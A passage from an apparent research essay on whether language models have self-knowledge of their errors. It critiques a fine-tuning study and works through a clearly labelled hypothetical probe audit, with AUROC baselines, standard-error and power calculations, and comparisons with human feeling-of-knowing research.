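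The closest study is by Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B half of the question-and-answer pairs in FictionalQA, then asked it in separate conversations for the answers and whether it knew them. They measured the match with

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where H is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model said "Yes" and F is the same share for incorrectly answered ones. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, and a d′ of 0 is chance. After the model had learned the facts, its d′ was 0.20. Park and colleagues then trained it on real trivia, rewarding correct answers and accurate verdicts about its own knowledge. Its d′ on the invented facts rose to 0.65, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68 if the underlying confidence follows two bell curves of equal width.

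This would be good evidence that the model could apply self-assessment to facts it had only just learned, but the published figures cast doubt on it. After the extra training, the model answered 51.09 per cent of the questions correctly, and its verdicts were right 48.97 per cent of the time, barely more than the 48.91 per cent it would have scored by always saying "No". A d′ of 0.65 fits these figures only if the model said "No" to almost everything, so either one of the figures is a misprint or the 0.65 is based on a handful of "Yes" answers.

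Park and colleagues also argue that invented facts rule out familiarity as a cue. Invented facts do rule out familiarity from before the experiment, but learning half of them can make the names in that half familiar. Park and colleagues describe no second copy of the model that learned the other half, which would have helped control for this.

Even the full design would have limits. Invented facts may behave differently from real ones, which is why *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) avoided them. The design also tests whether a model can tell what it has learned, not whether what it has learned is true. To create errors like the belief that Obama was born in Chicago, researchers would have to teach the model misleading facts too. *From Style to Facts* (2025) has pairs of mutually exclusive facts about the same invented subjects that would suit this purpose.

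### An audit with invented figures

Suppose a paper reports that a probe predicts a model's errors with an AUROC of 0.84 and concludes that the model knows what it doesn't know. An auditor runs the comparisons on 2,000 test questions, half of which the model answered correctly. A second model disagrees with the first on 400 questions, 200 that the first answered correctly and 200 that it got wrong. These figures are invented.

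| Test questions | Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | The model's own probe | 0.84 |
| All | Question-only predictor | 0.78 |
| All | Another model's probe | 0.82 |
| Compared within domains | The model's own probe | 0.68 |
| New domains | The model's own probe | 0.66 |
| Disagreement subset | The model's own probe | 0.57 |
| Disagreement subset | Another model's probe | 0.52 |

The probe is a useful predictor on this mix of questions, but someone who had only the questions could do nearly as well. Much of the probe's score comes from telling hard domains from easy ones. Within a domain, it ranks 68 per cent of pairs correctly, and it does about as well in new domains.

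The auditor still needs the question-only predictor's scores within domains and in new domains. If the predictor scored 0.58 within domains, the hidden states would probably contain information that it can't get from the questions. If it scored 0.68, cues such as question type or familiar names could explain the probe's whole within-domain score.

The other model's probe scores 0.82, so most of what the tested model's hidden states add to the question-only predictor is also available from a different model. The remaining 0.02 could be private information, or the tested model may represent questions better. Swapping the two models' roles would help distinguish these explanations, because better representations would also help predict the other model's errors.

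That leaves the disagreement subset, where the model's own probe leads by 0.05.

### Could 0.57 against 0.52 be luck?

Another 400 questions would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample to another. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for it. With A for the AUROC, n₁ wrong answers and n₀ right ones,

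SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀).

Q₁ is the probability that two random wrong answers both score higher than a random right one, and Q₂ the probability that one random wrong answer scores higher than two random right ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

For an AUROC of 0.57, Q₁ is 0.399, Q₂ is 0.414 and A² is 0.325. With 200 answers of each label,

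SE² = [0.245 + 199 × 0.074 + 199 × 0.089] / 40,000 ≈ 0.00082,

so the standard error is about 0.029. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side, from 0.51 to 0.63. The own probe therefore seems to do slightly better than chance. The other probe's 0.52 has the same standard error and an interval from 0.46 to 0.58, which includes 0.5.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the first probe is better because only its interval excludes chance. The relevant quantity is the difference of 0.05, which has a standard error of its own:

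SE_diff² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r SE₁SE₂.

Here r is the correlation between the two AUROCs across samples. Both probes rank the same questions, so a sample that happens to be easy to rank will tend to raise both scores. If each probe had its own set of questions, r would be 0. A paired comparison accounts for the correlation, and *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to make one for two tests on the same patients.

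| Correlation r | Standard error of the difference | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.041 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.01 to 0.09 |

The same two scores can thus be consistent with no advantage or rule out that possibility, depending on a correlation that papers rarely report. Researchers can avoid estimating this correlation by resampling the 400 questions, keeping both probes' scores for each question together, and calculating the difference each time. Ashuach and colleagues also made a paired comparison, using paired t-tests over ten held-out parts of the data, but these tests may overstate the certainty because any two of the ten probes share eight ninths of their training data.

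A larger dataset would help. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in AUROC from 0.52 to 0.57 would require about 820 answers of each label for each probe, by Hanley and McNeil's method. This assumes a one-sided test and separate questions for each probe. If models disagree on a fifth of the questions, each probe would need a test set of about 8,200 questions. Using the same questions for both probes would roughly halve that number if their AUROC estimates had a correlation of 0.5.

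The audit supports the modest claim that the probe ranks this model's errors well on this mix of questions, mostly using information that the questions or another model could supply. There is slight evidence that the probe also uses information specific to the model, but the disagreement subset puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, so even a statistically significant lead of 0.05 would not be conclusive. The audit does not test introspective access, because nobody asked the model for a verdict or altered its hidden states.

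### When cues in the questions are enough

The maker of a quiz app might reply that it doesn't matter whether the probe detects missing knowledge or only detects history questions. If the probe flags most of the wrong answers, the app can look those questions up.

This is a good reply as long as the mix of questions stays the same. The 0.84 then applies to the app's users, even though part of it comes from the subject, so the maker has no reason to give it up. Park and colleagues likewise note that a model can become more reliable without any self-knowledge by lowering its confidence on difficult-looking questions. The audit may also save the maker money. The question-only predictor scores 0.78 without using the model's hidden states, so it could send risky questions to a search engine before the model runs.

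Problems start when the mix of questions changes. If the app adds a history section, nearly every question there may get a high risk score, and the AUROC within the section may be closer to 0.68 than to 0.84. A user who asks only about history has this problem from the start. The app's maker can measure the AUROC in each domain, check the threshold and retrain the probe when the questions change. These are ordinary precautions for a predictor, and they apply whether or not the model has self-knowledge.

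### Whether people would pass

One could object that people would fail such tests too. Students judge what they know partly by how hard a question looks or how familiar a name sounds, yet few people would deny that students have some self-knowledge.

But psychologists do apply much of this standard to people. Nelson and colleagues compared students' feelings of knowing with base rates and with other people's feelings. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw words in large or small print and felt more confident that they would remember the large ones, but their confidence did not match how well they remembered them. Ferrara cites research in which people failed to notice that someone had swapped the outcome of their choice. Psychologists treat such results as limits on people's self-knowledge, and relying on the same cues should not count as self-knowledge in a model.

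The standard also doesn't require a high score. A model would pass if it beat a strong outsider by a margin as modest as the students' margin over base rates in the study by Nelson and colleagues.

Requiring researchers to alter the signal is a stricter test than any in the student experiments. Ferrara points out that an experimenter can't set a particular internal representation in a person and then ask about it. Researchers can do this with open models. Doing so addresses a gap in probe studies that the student experiments didn't have, because the students made the predictions themselves. If a model's own choices to answer or decline were more accurate than a strong outsider's predictions on questions of equal difficulty, it would be fair to credit the model with as much privileged information as the students had, even without altering its hidden states. Showing that those choices depend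 on a particular internal signal would still require the intervention.
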